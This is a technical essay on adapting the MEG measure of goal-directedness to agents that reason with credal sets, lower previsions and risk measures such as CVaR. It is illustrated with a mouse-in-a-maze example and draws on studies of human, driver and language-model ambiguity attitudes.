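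Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, prefer s-rectangular sets because they are less conservative and typically lead to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. Their sets limit the total error in each state's transition probabilities, and the state's actions share that limit. This is a sensible way to describe the errors in many simulators, which are unlikely to be wrong about every action in the most damaging way at once.

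### Can the odds depend on the coin?

The per-action minimum is correct if p may depend on how the coin lands. Suppose an opponent who wants the mouse to fail watches the toss and then hides the cheese, choosing p = 0.3 after heads and p = 0.8 after tails. The mouse then finds it a quarter of the time. If the opponent has to choose p before the toss, the mouse finds it half the time, even if the opponent knows that the mouse will toss a coin.

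Economists usually describe this difference as one of timing. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish randomizing before the unknown state is settled from randomizing afterwards. Only randomizing afterwards hedges, because it evens out the payoffs across states. If the randomization comes first, the decision maker still ends up with one of the original bets and all its ambiguity. They add that an early coin toss can make things worse. If a coin decides whether someone bets on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing, that person has to think about two unfamiliar climates instead of one.

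Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the standard framework in decision theory resolves the ambiguous state before any coin toss, and so presupposes that a coin toss removes ambiguity. They analyze the opposite order, in which the agent values the bet it would hold after each result of the toss and then averages those values. They consider the two orders equally plausible, and note that many problems with several sources of uncertainty don't specify an order.

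*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models intermediate cases, in which nature chooses a set of distributions before the agent moves and a distribution from that set afterwards. For the mouse, suppose nature first narrows p to an interval of width w within the range from 0.3 to 0.8, and can pick any p in that interval after the coin lands. The coin toss is then worth (1 − w)/2, which is 0.25 if nature rules nothing out in advance (w = 0.5) and 0.5 if it fixes p in advance (w = 0). The toss is better than the crumb only if w is below 0.2.

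For an evaluator, whether the cheese is hidden before or after the toss matters less than this literature may suggest. If a machine hides the cheese after the toss but cannot detect the result, the same p applies to heads and tails, and the mouse is still guaranteed 0.5. The per-policy minimum is therefore the natural default for a maze or a simulator. The per-action minimum suits environments containing someone who can observe the action, or the random numbers used to choose it, and respond.

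Aryal and colleagues' software agent has operations for both cases. Their classical mixture takes the worst case in each of two sets of distributions and then averages the results, which gives 0.25 for the toss if each result of the coin has its own set. Fixing p, averaging over the coin, and then taking the worst case over p gives 0.5.

The mouse must also stick to the result of the toss. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) explain in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that an ambiguity-averse person may want to toss the coin again after it lands, and may end up taking the safe option. If the toss comes up left, going left is now worth 0.3 and the crumb is worth 0.4, so a mouse that reconsiders takes the crumb, as the per-action minimum predicts. A program that computes action probabilities and leaves the draw to a random number generator can't reconsider, so the per-policy minimum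 suits it better.

The functional also matters, because its caution may or may not extend to the coin toss. Take CVaR at level 0.7 with a reference probability of p = 0.55. If CVaR is used to represent doubt about p, it admits values from 0.36 to 0.79, and the coin toss is worth 0.5. If it is used to represent a dislike of chance, the toss is worth its average over the worst 70% of cases. Failures make up 50% and successes the remaining 20%, so that average is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. According to *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023), Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann have classified risk measures by whether a random decision can ever lower the risk when the probabilities are known. It can't for CVaR, because the CVaR of a random choice between two policies is never better than the average of their separate CVaRs.

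### What people do with the coin

Experiments give some idea of which version describes real decision makers. Kuzmics and his colleagues tested whether people want the coin toss, which they call the Raiffa hedge. Participants could bet on a white ball, with a known 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow, whose proportions in another urn were unknown. Some could also let a fair coin decide between green and yellow, which wins 50% of the time. A third party tossed the coin after the draw from the urns, and the experimenter placed the resulting bet, so timing and commitment were not a problem.

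With the coin available, 37% of participants chose white and 26% chose the coin. Among participants who first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge and one describing the bet from the point of view of each result of the toss, 23% chose white and 55% chose the coin. When the experimenters didn't offer the coin, white's share rose from 45% to 58% after similar videos, although the change in choices was not statistically significant. Many people evidently see the point of the hedge once someone explains it and offers to carry it out for them. But nearly a quarter still preferred a bet that is worse than the coin toss whatever the urn contains, and neither version of the minimum explains their choice if the toss counts as a separate option.

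Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, varied the timing. Participants chose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with an unknown mix that paid slightly more. When they made a single choice, about half showed strict ambiguity aversion. Others made several choices, and a die selected one for payment, so someone who chose the unknown bag for both colours would be fully hedged. Only 25% to 29% of these participants showed ambiguity aversion, and it made little difference whether the die was rolled before or after the draw from the bags. About half of the ambiguity-averse people behaved as if they had hedged, even when the order of events should have prevented it. So an evaluator who knows when the cheese was hidden still doesn't know which minimum the agent uses.

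### From values to scores

The score is easy to compute with the per-action minimum. The three actions have fixed values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a policy's value is their weighted average, so the ordinary algorithm for MEG works unchanged.

The per-policy minimum requires finding the most random policy at each level of guaranteed value. For levels above that of the uniformly random policy, which is 0.47 here, we can maximise the entropy H(π) plus β times the guaranteed value, for each positive β. This expression is concave in the policy and linear in P, so for a convex credal set we can exchange the maximum and the minimum:

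max over π of { H(π) + β · min over P of E_P[X] } = min over P of log Z_β(P)

where Z_β(P) is the sum of exp(β · E_P[X | d]) over the actions. The policy we want is therefore an ordinary Boltzmann policy, computed with whichever distribution in K makes log Z_β smallest. For the mouse, Z_β is e^(βp) + e^(β(1−p)) + e^(0.4β), which is smallest at p = 0.5 for every positive β. Left and right always get equal probabilities, and as β grows these rise from one third each to one half each.

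So the per-policy minimum leads back to a single distribution, which the problem determines, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess it. This agrees with a 2017 theorem by Kuzmics, which Kuzmics and colleagues cite. The theorem implies that if an agent can randomize and commit to the result, any choice it makes that fits ambiguity aversion also fits expected utility. Here, the coin toss is one of the best policies for an expected utility maximiser who believes that p is 0.5.

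The exact limits of the interval therefore matter little here. Any interval that contains 0.5 gives the same policies above the random level. If the evidence instead placed p between 0.55 and 0.8, the worst distribution would be p = 0.55, and these policies would match those for expected utility at p = 0.55.

Guarantee levels below the random policy's need separate treatment. At these levels, the most random policy leans towards one of the two directions. With p between 0.3 and 0.8, it leans towards the right, which has the lower worst case. Its probabilities are those of a Boltzmann policy with a negative β and p = 0.8.

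The scores, in nats, are as follows.

| Policy | Expected utility at p = 0.55 | Per-action minimum | Per-policy minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.10 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Always the crumb | 1.10, as a perfect minimiser | 1.10, as a perfect maximiser | 0.04, as worse than random |
| Fair coin between left and right | 0.14 | 0.20, as worse than random | 0.41 |

In the first column, always going left is the unique best policy and always taking the crumb is the unique worst, so both get the maximum score. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, slightly above the random policy's 0.47. The Boltzmann policy with the same expected utility as the coin toss goes left with probability 0.58, right with probability 0.25 and takes the crumb with probability 0.17. The average log probability it gives the mouse's moves is (log 0.58 + log 0.25)/2 = −0.96, which is 0.14 higher than uniform guessing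 would give.

In the second column, going left is worth 0.3, the same as acting at random, so the hypothesis that the mouse maximises the per-action minimum doesn't help predict that it goes left. The coin toss is worth less, 0.25, so its best-fitting policy has a negative β. That policy gives left, right and the crumb probabilities of 0.27, 0.62 and 0.12, for a score of 0.20.

In the third column, the coin toss is the unique best policy, and no other policy predicts its moves better than it does. Its two moves have probability one half each, so it scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. Always taking the crumb scores almost zero, even though the crumb has the highest lower prevision of the three actions. This is because the random policy hedges by going left and right equally often, which guarantees 0.47 against the crumb's 0.4. The policy that best predicts the crumb-taking mouse gives the crumb a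 probability of only 0.35, barely more than the random policy's one third.

Always going left also scores 0.41 in the third column, which is misleading. Its lower prevision is 0.3, far below the random policy's. It scores well because the best-fitting policy is the coin toss, which gives going left a probability of one half, and MEG measures only how probable the mouse's moves are under that policy. This can't happen with ordinary MEG, because its best-fitting policy always has the same expected utility as the observed one. With a lower prevision, the two policies' values can differ, so an evaluator should publish the observed policy's own lower prevision next to its score.

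The score also depends on which actions the evaluator lists. If the evaluator counts tossing the coin as a fourth action, with a value of 0.5, a mouse that always tosses the coin gets the full log 4 = 1.39 nats under the per-action minimum. Under the per-policy minimum it gets only log 4 − log 3 = 0.29 nats, because choosing between going left, going right and tossing the coin with equal probabilities also guarantees 0.5.

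### Which properties of MEG survive

MEG's proofs rely on expected utility to different degrees, so some properties carry over and others don't.

Under a coherent functional, adding a constant to utility or multiplying it by a positive constant still doesn't change the score, whichever minimum the evaluator uses.

Under the entropic functional, adding a constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged, but rescaling the utilities can change it. Suppose an evaluator applies the functional to each action with a reference probability of p = 0.55 and θ = 1. Going left is then worth 0.43, going right 0.33 and the crumb 0.40, and a mouse that always goes left scores 1.10. If the evaluator doubles all the utilities but keeps θ = 1, the values become 0.65, 0.49 and 0.80. Going left is now worth almost exactly the average of the three, so the same mouse scores practically zero.

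Ordinary MEG gives a policy the same score for a utility X and for −X. With lower previsions the two scores can differ, because the lower prevision of −X is minus the upper prevision of X. If each action is valued at its minimum, going left, going right and taking the crumb are worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 to a mouse that wants cheese, and −0.8, −0.7 and −0.4 to a mouse that wants to avoid it. The crumb is the best action in both cases, so a mouse that always takes it scores 1.10 for both X and −X. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for X and 1.10 for −X.

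A negative β is also harder to interpret, because it describes an agent that prefers actions with a poor guarantee. An agent cautiously avoiding cheese would instead judge actions by their highest probability of meeting it. An evaluator who suspects avoidance should compute a separate score for −X and use only positive values of β for both X and −X.

No score can be negative, because the uniformly random policy is the most random policy at its own level of value and so always belongs to the comparison set. If the agent's actions don't affect the utility under any distribution in K, every score is zero, because all policies have the same value and the comparison set contains only the random policy. Neither argument depends on how the evaluator values policies.

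The score is at most log n, but with the per-policy minimum, even a perfect maximiser may be unable to reach that bound. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a unique optimal policy reaches it, using the fact that some optimal policy is always deterministic. With the per-policy minimum, the mouse's best policy is instead a coin toss, which can score only 0.41 out of 1.10.

A theorem in Grand-Clément's notes limits the loss. If the uncertainty about a decision has k dimensions, some best policy mixes at most k + 1 of the n actions. When the best policy is unique, it therefore scores at least log n − log(k + 1). The mouse faces one unknown number, so k = 1 and the minimum score is log 3 − log 2, which is what the coin toss gets. With a hundred actions and one unknown number, the loss would be at most 0.69 nats out of 4.61. Dividing the score by the best policy's score would remove the loss,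 but the result would no longer be in nats.

In the original measure, policies with the same expected utility form a convex set, so only one of them has maximum entropy. Policies with the same lower prevision generally don't form a convex set, so more than one can tie for maximum entropy. For example, if p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, two of the policies that guarantee exactly 0.4 tie. One goes left with probability 0.48, takes the crumb with probability 0.36 and goes right with probability 0.16. The other swaps the probabilities of left and right. Their average is outside the set because it guarantees 0.46 rather than 0.4.

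The definition can handle ties because it takes whichever policy predicts best. But tiny changes in the credal set can create or remove ties, which can change the score by more than any evidence about the cheese could justify. With p between 0.3 and 0.71, always going left scores 0.41. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, always going left ties with always going right as the worst policy, so it enters the comparison set and scores 1.10.

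All of these problems occur below the random policy's level. Above it, uniqueness holds because the policies that guarantee *at least* a given value form a convex set. The simplest fix is to define the comparison set by "at least" instead of "exactly", which removes every policy that does worse than random. Always taking the crumb then scores 0 instead of 0.04, while always going left and the coin toss still score 0.41 whether the interval ends at 0.7, 0.71 or 0.8. This definition, together with a separate score for −X, seems to be the best form of the per-policy measure. The drawback is that always going right also scores 0.41, for the same misleading reason as always going left.

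### Optimization power over the same actions

Optimization power depends only on how the actions are ranked, which makes the effect of the lower prevision easier to see. Each of the three actions has a baseline probability of one third. At p = 0.55, taking the crumb ranks last. A random choice is certain to do at least as well, so taking the crumb scores 0 bits. By lower prevision, taking the crumb ranks first and a random choice matches it one time in three, so its score rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The score for going left drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58, and the score for going right drops from 0.58 to 0.

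These figures leave out the coin toss. To include it, the evaluator can rank all possible mixtures of the three actions by their per-policy minimum and spread the baseline evenly over them. About 42% of mixtures guarantee at least as much as the crumb, so the crumb scores 1.26 bits. About 92% guarantee at least as much as always going left, so that policy scores 0.13 bits. No other mixture matches the coin toss, so its score has no upper limit unless the evaluator rounds the probabilities. This ranking separates the mouse that tosses a coin from the mouse that always goes left, while the per-policy version of MEG gives both mice 0.41 nats.

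## Telling a cautious agent from an aimless one

An evaluator who uses expected utility will struggle to explain why the mouse takes the crumb, since no value of p makes that the best action. If the evaluator allows only positive values of β, the mouse's MEG is zero, the same as for a mouse that moves at random. This score is badly wrong if the mouse takes the crumb out of caution.

Three explanations account equally well for the mouse taking the crumb. First, the mouse may want cheese but judge each direction by its own worst p, without considering hedging between them. Second, the evaluator may have the utility wrong. Suppose the evaluator gave the crumb a utility of 0.4 because it holds 40% as much cheese, but the mouse values each bite less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, the crumb is worth √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and an ordinary maximiser of expected utility takes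 it whenever p is between 0.37 and 0.63. With the corrected utility, this mouse gets the full MEG of 1.10 nats. Third, the mouse may not care about cheese at all and take the crumb from habit.

### A bet with known odds

To separate the first two explanations, the experimenter can remove the crumb and open a third tunnel, which contains cheese if a fair coin landed heads. The cautious mouse values the third tunnel at 0.5, the left at 0.3 and the right at 0.2, so it takes the third. A mouse that believes p is 0.55 goes left. The shape of its utility function makes no difference, because all three options lead to either the whole cheese or nothing.

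A mouse that believes p is exactly 0.5 would be indifferent, so the experimenter should also try a tunnel with a slightly lower chance of cheese. At 0.45, any mouse with a single belief prefers one of the guesses, while the cautious mouse still prefers the tunnel. If going left is the only alternative, the cautious mouse keeps choosing the tunnel until the tunnel's chance of cheese falls to 0.3. This switching point is the mouse's lower prevision for going left. Its lower prevision for going right is 0.2.

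Both directions need testing because a mouse that switches at 0.3 for going left may simply believe that p is 0.3. In that case it will switch at 0.7 for going right, and the two switching points will add up to 1. The cautious mouse's switching points add up to 0.5, and the difference from 1 is the width of its interval for p.

The mouse's choices at known odds also reveal its utility. If it must choose between the crumb and a tunnel with a known chance of cheese, it should switch to the tunnel when that chance reaches 0.4 if its utility is proportional to the amount of cheese, and 0.63 if its utility is proportional to the square root of the amount. It makes sense to measure utility first, since every later comparison with the crumb depends on it.

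| Options | Cautious mouse, p from 0.3 to 0.8 | Square-root utility, p = 0.55 | Aimless mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, crumb | Crumb | Crumb | Any |
| Left, right, coin tunnel | Tunnel | Left | Any |
| Left, right, crumb, coin tunnel | Tunnel | Crumb | Any |
| Left, right, crumb, after evidence narrows p to 0.45–0.65 | Left | Crumb | Any |
| Left, right, crumb, with the cheese in view on the left | Left | Left | Any |

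A mouse that chose at random would match the cautious mouse in all five tests about once in 324 attempts. The last test identifies a mouse that takes crumbs out of habit, because such a mouse ignores cheese it can see. The test also checks whether the mouse can go left. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a more general method of checking ability by Everitt and co-authors, which measures an agent's abilities separately and then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

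A mouse that tosses its own coin and sticks to the result can guarantee 0.5 without the tunnel, so it has no reason to prefer the tunnel. But such a mouse would not have taken the crumb.

To rank two agents by their aversion to uncertainty, economists need a benchmark, a set of options that count as free of uncertainty. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Ghirardato and Marinacci chose constant payoffs because these are free of uncertainty in any decision problem. The crumb is a constant payoff, and its drawback as a benchmark is that both mice in the table take it, for different reasons. A bet with known odds and the same prizes avoids this problem, provided the agent believes the stated odds.

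### Testing people one at a time

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed a richer version of this test with 154 people. Each person repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, whose prices changed each time. Each security paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn. An otherwise identical experiment, in which participants knew that every state had a probability of one third, shows how inconsistent people are even without ambiguity.

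For each person and each theory, the researchers computed how much they would have to shrink the budgets to make the choices consistent with the theory. A score of 1 means no shrinking was needed. Only 20 people were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function, and nobody was perfectly consistent with expected utility. About 29% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. Two alternatives did better. One values an option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, and the other keeps a single probability distribution but drops the expected utility formula. Taking the better of these two for each person raised the share above 0.9 to 50%. Each alternative was the better fit for about half the sample.

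For most people, the best-fitting weight on the worst case was only slightly above the neutral value of one half. People's choices were also as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known. So caution as strong as the mouse's seems unusual in people, and an evaluator should test each agent for it rather than assume it.

The experiment also suggests looking at how holdings respond to prices. Holding equal amounts of the two uncertain securities removes all exposure to the unknown proportion. Someone who uses a lower prevision will hold exactly equal amounts over a range of prices, whereas someone whose aversion is smooth will adjust their holdings with almost every price change.

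### Inferring a driver's credal set

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does, usually assuming that the agent minimises expected cost. In 2017 Majumdar, Singh, Mandlekar and Pavone proposed inferring the agent's credal set too, by modelling the agent as using an unknown coherent risk measure. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the method.

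If the mouse prefers going left to a known 25% chance of cheese, its credal set can't contain any p below 0.25. Singh and colleagues' algorithm rules out distributions in a similar way, using continuous actions such as braking. It starts with every distribution over the possible disturbances. If the observed action is optimal, there must be some distribution under which braking slightly more or slightly less would not reduce the expected cost. Among all such distributions, a linear program finds the one that gives the observed action the highest expected cost. The algorithm then removes every distribution under which the action's expected cost is higher than that, because the agent's set can't contain any of them. Each further action can remove more distributions, but never one that belongs in the set.

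With strictly convex costs and enough demonstrations, predictions based on the remaining set become exact. This requires recovering only the parts of the set that affect behaviour. In a simulation with three possible disturbances and a known cost function, about ten demonstrations were enough for accurate predictions.

They then tested ten people in a driving simulator. Each followed a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each drove for one minute of practice, one to provide training data and one to test the predictions. Exact cuts are intractable for plans with several steps, so the researchers fitted the cost weights and the credal set by maximum likelihood, using a Boltzmann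 model of choice like the one in MEG.

For the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, the fitted model predicted the distance with 22% less error than a model that minimised expected cost. For a driver who followed at about three car lengths, the difference was under 3%. The set inferred for the cautious driver gave braking a probability between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3. When the cars were close, the fitted model correctly predicted that this driver would brake, while the expected-cost model predicted that the driver would close the gap. The fitted model did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, which the researchers attribute partly to overfitting.

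These results show that the drivers did not minimise expected cost under the true probabilities, but are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion. The expected-cost model used the true probabilities, which nobody had told the drivers. A driver who believed that the lead car brakes 70% of the time would also keep a long distance, and the inferred range doesn't include 0.3. An expected-cost model with a fitted belief would have been a fairer comparison.

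Singh and colleagues consider whether different costs explain the behaviour. For the cautious driver, the two models learned very similar cost weights, so the improvement came mainly from the credal set. This rules out only explanations that reweight the same six features. A differently shaped penalty for near-collisions might have done equally well. However, Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the behaviour looks right can turn into "cost function hacking".

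Other researchers have assumed more about the functional or chosen the data more carefully. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learns the parameters of an agent's risk preferences by gradient descent, with examples from a grid world and ride-sharing. This requires a less flexible model than an unrestricted credal set. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses active learning, in which the learner chooses which situations to observe. For a credal set, the informative situations are those near the agent's switching points, such as a tunnel where the chance of cheese is close to 0.3.

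### Ambiguity attitudes in language models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Drawing a red ball paid the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B's instruction-tuned version seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. Like the aimless mouse, an agent that ignores the question can look indifferent to ambiguity.

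One of the models, Qwen3-4B, followed expected value closely when the odds were given and it could reason before answering, but its preference for the known urn has at least two explanations other than caution. The bets paid only on red, so a model that assigned red a lower probability in the unknown urn would make the same choices. Repeating the test with the prize on black would settle this. Because the prizes were equal, a model that rated both urns equally but broke ties in favour of the known one would also choose it every time. Offering a slightly larger prize for the unknown urn would show how strong the preference is.

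The preference is also easy to change. Tak and colleagues weakened it in Qwen3-4B by adding a direction associated with sadness to the model's activations, but prompting the model to act sad slightly strengthened the preference. An evaluator should therefore measure the preference under the same prompts and settings as the behaviour being scored.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses Ellsberg-style gambles to estimate how closely the choices of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, follow expected utility. This sensitivity plays the same role as β in MEG. For GPT-4o, the estimate fell from 110 to 52 as the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, rose from 0 to 1.5. The results for Claude were inconclusive. Helzner stresses that his statistical model can't detect ambiguity aversion. It can represent an ambiguity-averse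 agent as one with pessimistic beliefs and high sensitivity, and it treats choices that beliefs can't explain as noise.

Such a model can include a lower prevision, but the fit is awkward. As Helzner explains, the minimum has kinks, and the standard estimation software requires smooth functions. Smoothing the kinks adds a parameter that is hard to distinguish from the sensitivity.

Separating caution from noise is easier when the odds are known. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits one parameter for risk aversion and another for consistency. Claude and DeepSeek both sought risk, DeepSeek very consistently and Claude less so. Adding an ambiguity parameter to such a model would be sensible if the model already describes the agent's attitude to known risks well, but it may not. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*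 (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of human risk-taking, captured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

### Too many explanations

Allowing a credal set makes more behaviour look sensible, so an explanation becomes harder to prove wrong. With a single p, only four of the six rankings of left, right and the crumb can occur, because the crumb never comes first. With an interval and the per-action lower prevision, all six can occur, so no ranking could count against the claim that the mouse wants cheese.

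Bets with known odds rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. For instance, a mouse that prefers both guesses to the coin tunnel can't be using a lower prevision. But an evaluator who can also choose the functional can switch to the upper prevision, which values the guesses at 0.8 and 0.7. If the evaluator can choose the utility as well, almost any behaviour is optimal for some combination of credal set, functional and utility.

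Beliefs and utilities can be hard to separate in practice, even when the choices contain enough information in principle. Helzner found that a change in one can offset a change in the other, because choices depend on them only through expected utility. Adding gambles with known odds identifies the utilities in theory, but in his simulations, replacing half of 50 uncertain choices with such gambles narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%. The mouse's switching points are more informative because the experimenter adjusts the odds until the mouse changes its choice.

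Kosoy's measure discourages contrived explanations by penalizing complicated utilities and unusual beliefs. Nobody appears to have extended that penalty to credal sets, so the calculation here is new. Suppose a mouse takes the crumb ten times, and then takes the coin tunnel ten times when the alternatives are left and right. An explanation's total penalty is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to specify the choices it fails to predict. Stating probabilities to one decimal place gives 11 possible values of p and 66 possible intervals, and the utility curve is one of eight.

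| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for ten crumbs | Bits for ten tunnels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 31.7 |
| Habit of taking the crumb | 1.6 | 0 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Square-root utility, one p | 6.5 | 0 | 15.8 | 22.3 |
| Lower prevision, interval for p | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

After the ten crumbs alone, habit is the explanation that takes by far the fewest bits. The last two explanations differ by only 0.4 bits, and that difference depends on how many utility curves are on the list. The tunnel choices determine which explanation is best, because no single belief can make the tunnel better than both guesses. A complexity penalty therefore helps only if the agent has faced varied choices.

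The penalty also fails to rule out the credal set that contains every p, because "any p is possible" is a very short description and a mouse with that set would make the same twenty choices. Penalizing the distance between the standard prior and the nearest distribution in the set wouldn't help, because the set of all distributions contains the standard prior. To tell this mouse from one with the interval from 0.3 to 0.8, the evaluator needs another choice, such as one between going left and a known 25% chance of cheese. The mouse with the interval goes left, and the mouse that considers any p possible takes the known chance.

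Some differences between agents remain hidden even after the evaluator has measured every switching point. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) distinguishes how much ambiguity an agent perceives from how it reacts to that ambiguity. Suppose one mouse thinks p is between 0.3 and 0.8 and considers only the worst case. Another thinks p is between 0.1 and 1, and gives the worst case a weight of 7/9 and the best case 2/9. The second mouse values going left at 7/9 × 0.1 + 2/9 × 1 = 0.3 and going right at 7/9 × 0 + 2/9 × 0.9 = 0.2, the same values as the first mouse. Smooth models of ambiguity aversion have a similar problem. Dembo and colleagues note that the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility enter these models only as a product, so choices can't identify them separately.

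In this maze the two mice get the same per-action score, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which is which. The difference matters once they learn more. If new evidence convinces both that p is between 0.45 and 0.65, the first values going left at 0.45 and the second at 0.49, so only the first would choose a tunnel with a known chance of 0.47 over going left. This test works only if both mice draw the same conclusion from the evidence, which is a further assumption about how they learn.

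## Scoring behaviour over many steps

The mouse in the maze makes one choice, but most behaviour people want to score is a sequence of choices, each affecting what the agent can do next. MEG handles sequences by working backwards from the last step, which relies on a property that expectation has but most of its replacements lack.

### Why expectation splits into steps

The backward calculation for MEG is called soft value iteration. It gives each state s a value V(s), computed from the values of the states that can follow it:

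Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the immediate utility of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the available actions. The Boltzmann policy takes action a with probability exp(β·(Q(s, a) − V(s))). MacDermott and colleagues also use the β that best predicts the agent's actions for sequences.

The first line covers only one step, yet the result is correct for the whole sequence because of the tower property. This property means that the expectation of X equals the average of the expectations we could have after learning more. Suppose two fair coins decide the gamble with equally likely payoffs of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The first coin chooses between a branch with payoffs 0 and 10 and a branch with payoffs 4 and 6, and the second coin chooses the payoff within that branch. Each branch has an expected utility of 5, so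 the whole gamble is worth 5, the same as the direct average of the four payoffs.

CVaR at level 0.5 doesn't split in this way. Its value over all four payoffs is 2. After the first coin lands, the CVaR is 0 in one branch and 4 in the other. Applying CVaR again to these two values gives 0.

This difference can reverse a choice. Suppose another plan yields a certain 0.5 in the first branch and a certain 4.5 in the second. After the toss, this plan has a higher CVaR than the gamble in both branches (0.5 against 0 in the first, 4.5 against 4 in the second). Before the toss, its CVaR is lower than the gamble's (0.5 against 2). An agent that maximises CVaR at every stage would therefore choose the gamble and then abandon it, however the coin lands.

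A way of valuing payoffs is time consistent if a ranking that holds at every later stage also holds at the start. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show that this is true exactly when today's value can be computed from tomorrow's values. They also describe weaker conditions, including one that requires only that a position acceptable in every scenario tomorrow is acceptable today. CVaR fails even this weaker condition. In the earlier coin toss between a certain 2 and the four-payoff gamble, the CVaR is 1.5 before the toss and 2 after it, whichever way the coin lands. An agent that insists on at least 1.8 would therefore reject the offer before the toss and accept it afterwards.

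The entropic risk measure does split. With θ = 0.5, the two branches are worth 1.37 and 4.76, and combining them gives 2.42, the same as the direct calculation. According to Acciaio and Penner, a convex risk measure that meets a continuity condition is time consistent exactly when the penalty for a distribution is the penalty for its first step plus the expected penalty for the later ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up in this way. The gamble's worst distribution has a penalty of 1.66, of which 0.52 is for the first coin and 1.14 for the second.

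Time inconsistency affects how the evaluator interprets behaviour as well as how the score is calculated. An agent that commits to a plan at the start and one that reconsiders at every step may behave differently even if they have the same goal, functional and credal set. The evaluator therefore has to specify which kind of agent the score assumes.

### A backward calculation that overestimates CVaR

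CVaR can be computed backwards for a fixed policy if the level is allowed to change along the way. At level 0.5, CVaR allows an adversary to double the probability of any outcome. If the adversary doubles the probability of the first branch, making it certain, it can't also change the probabilities of the second coin. The level in that branch therefore rises to 1, and the branch's value is its plain average of 5. If the adversary leaves the first coin fair, the level stays at 0.5 in both branches, and their values of 0 and 4 average 2. This is the lowest value the adversary can achieve, and it is the correct CVaR.

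In 2015, Chow and co-authors proposed optimising policies in the same way, by treating the current level as part of the state. Many later algorithms used this idea, but Hau and colleagues showed that it can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the algorithm divides the levels.

In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10. The objective is CVaR at 0.5. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of the outcomes is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the backward calculation gives 4.

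The error comes from choosing the action after the level. In the first state, the gamble is better than the certain 0 only at levels above 0.6. The calculation lets the agent switch between them according to the adversary's choice, so the adversary does best by setting the level to exactly 0.6, which gives 4. A real agent in the first state doesn't observe any level chosen by an adversary, and its worst case depends on its policy.

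Godbout and Durand (2025) trace such failures to contradictory requirements on the level in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In the counterexample, the policy takes the certain 0 only if the level is at most 0.6. But the true CVaR of that choice puts all the weight on the first state, which implies a level of 1, at which the policy would gamble instead. They prove that the backward value of a policy is never below its true CVaR, and that the two are equal if the policy doesn't depend on the level.

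They also prove that in some cases no single policy that tracks the level is optimal for every starting level. In a version of the example with a third action, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the first state with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

A benchmark that is too high would make an evaluator underrate good agents. In Hau and colleagues' example, an agent that takes the certain 0 is optimal but would appear to fall 4 units short. The entropic value at risk has the same problem, and an earlier backward method for it was wrong even for a fixed policy. Value at risk is an exception. Hau and colleagues give an exact method for it, which works because the agent's actions and the levels are both chosen to maximise the value, so the order of the choices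 doesn't matter. Value at risk still has its other defects, including the possibility of sure loss.

### What the limiting theorems rule out

Marthe and colleagues showed that ordinary backward calculation can exactly optimise only the expectation, exponential utility, and functionals that rank policies in the same way as one of these. Their result applies to a finite number of steps without discounting, and to functionals that change continuously with the distribution of the total reward. The risk-averse form of exponential utility is the entropic risk measure.

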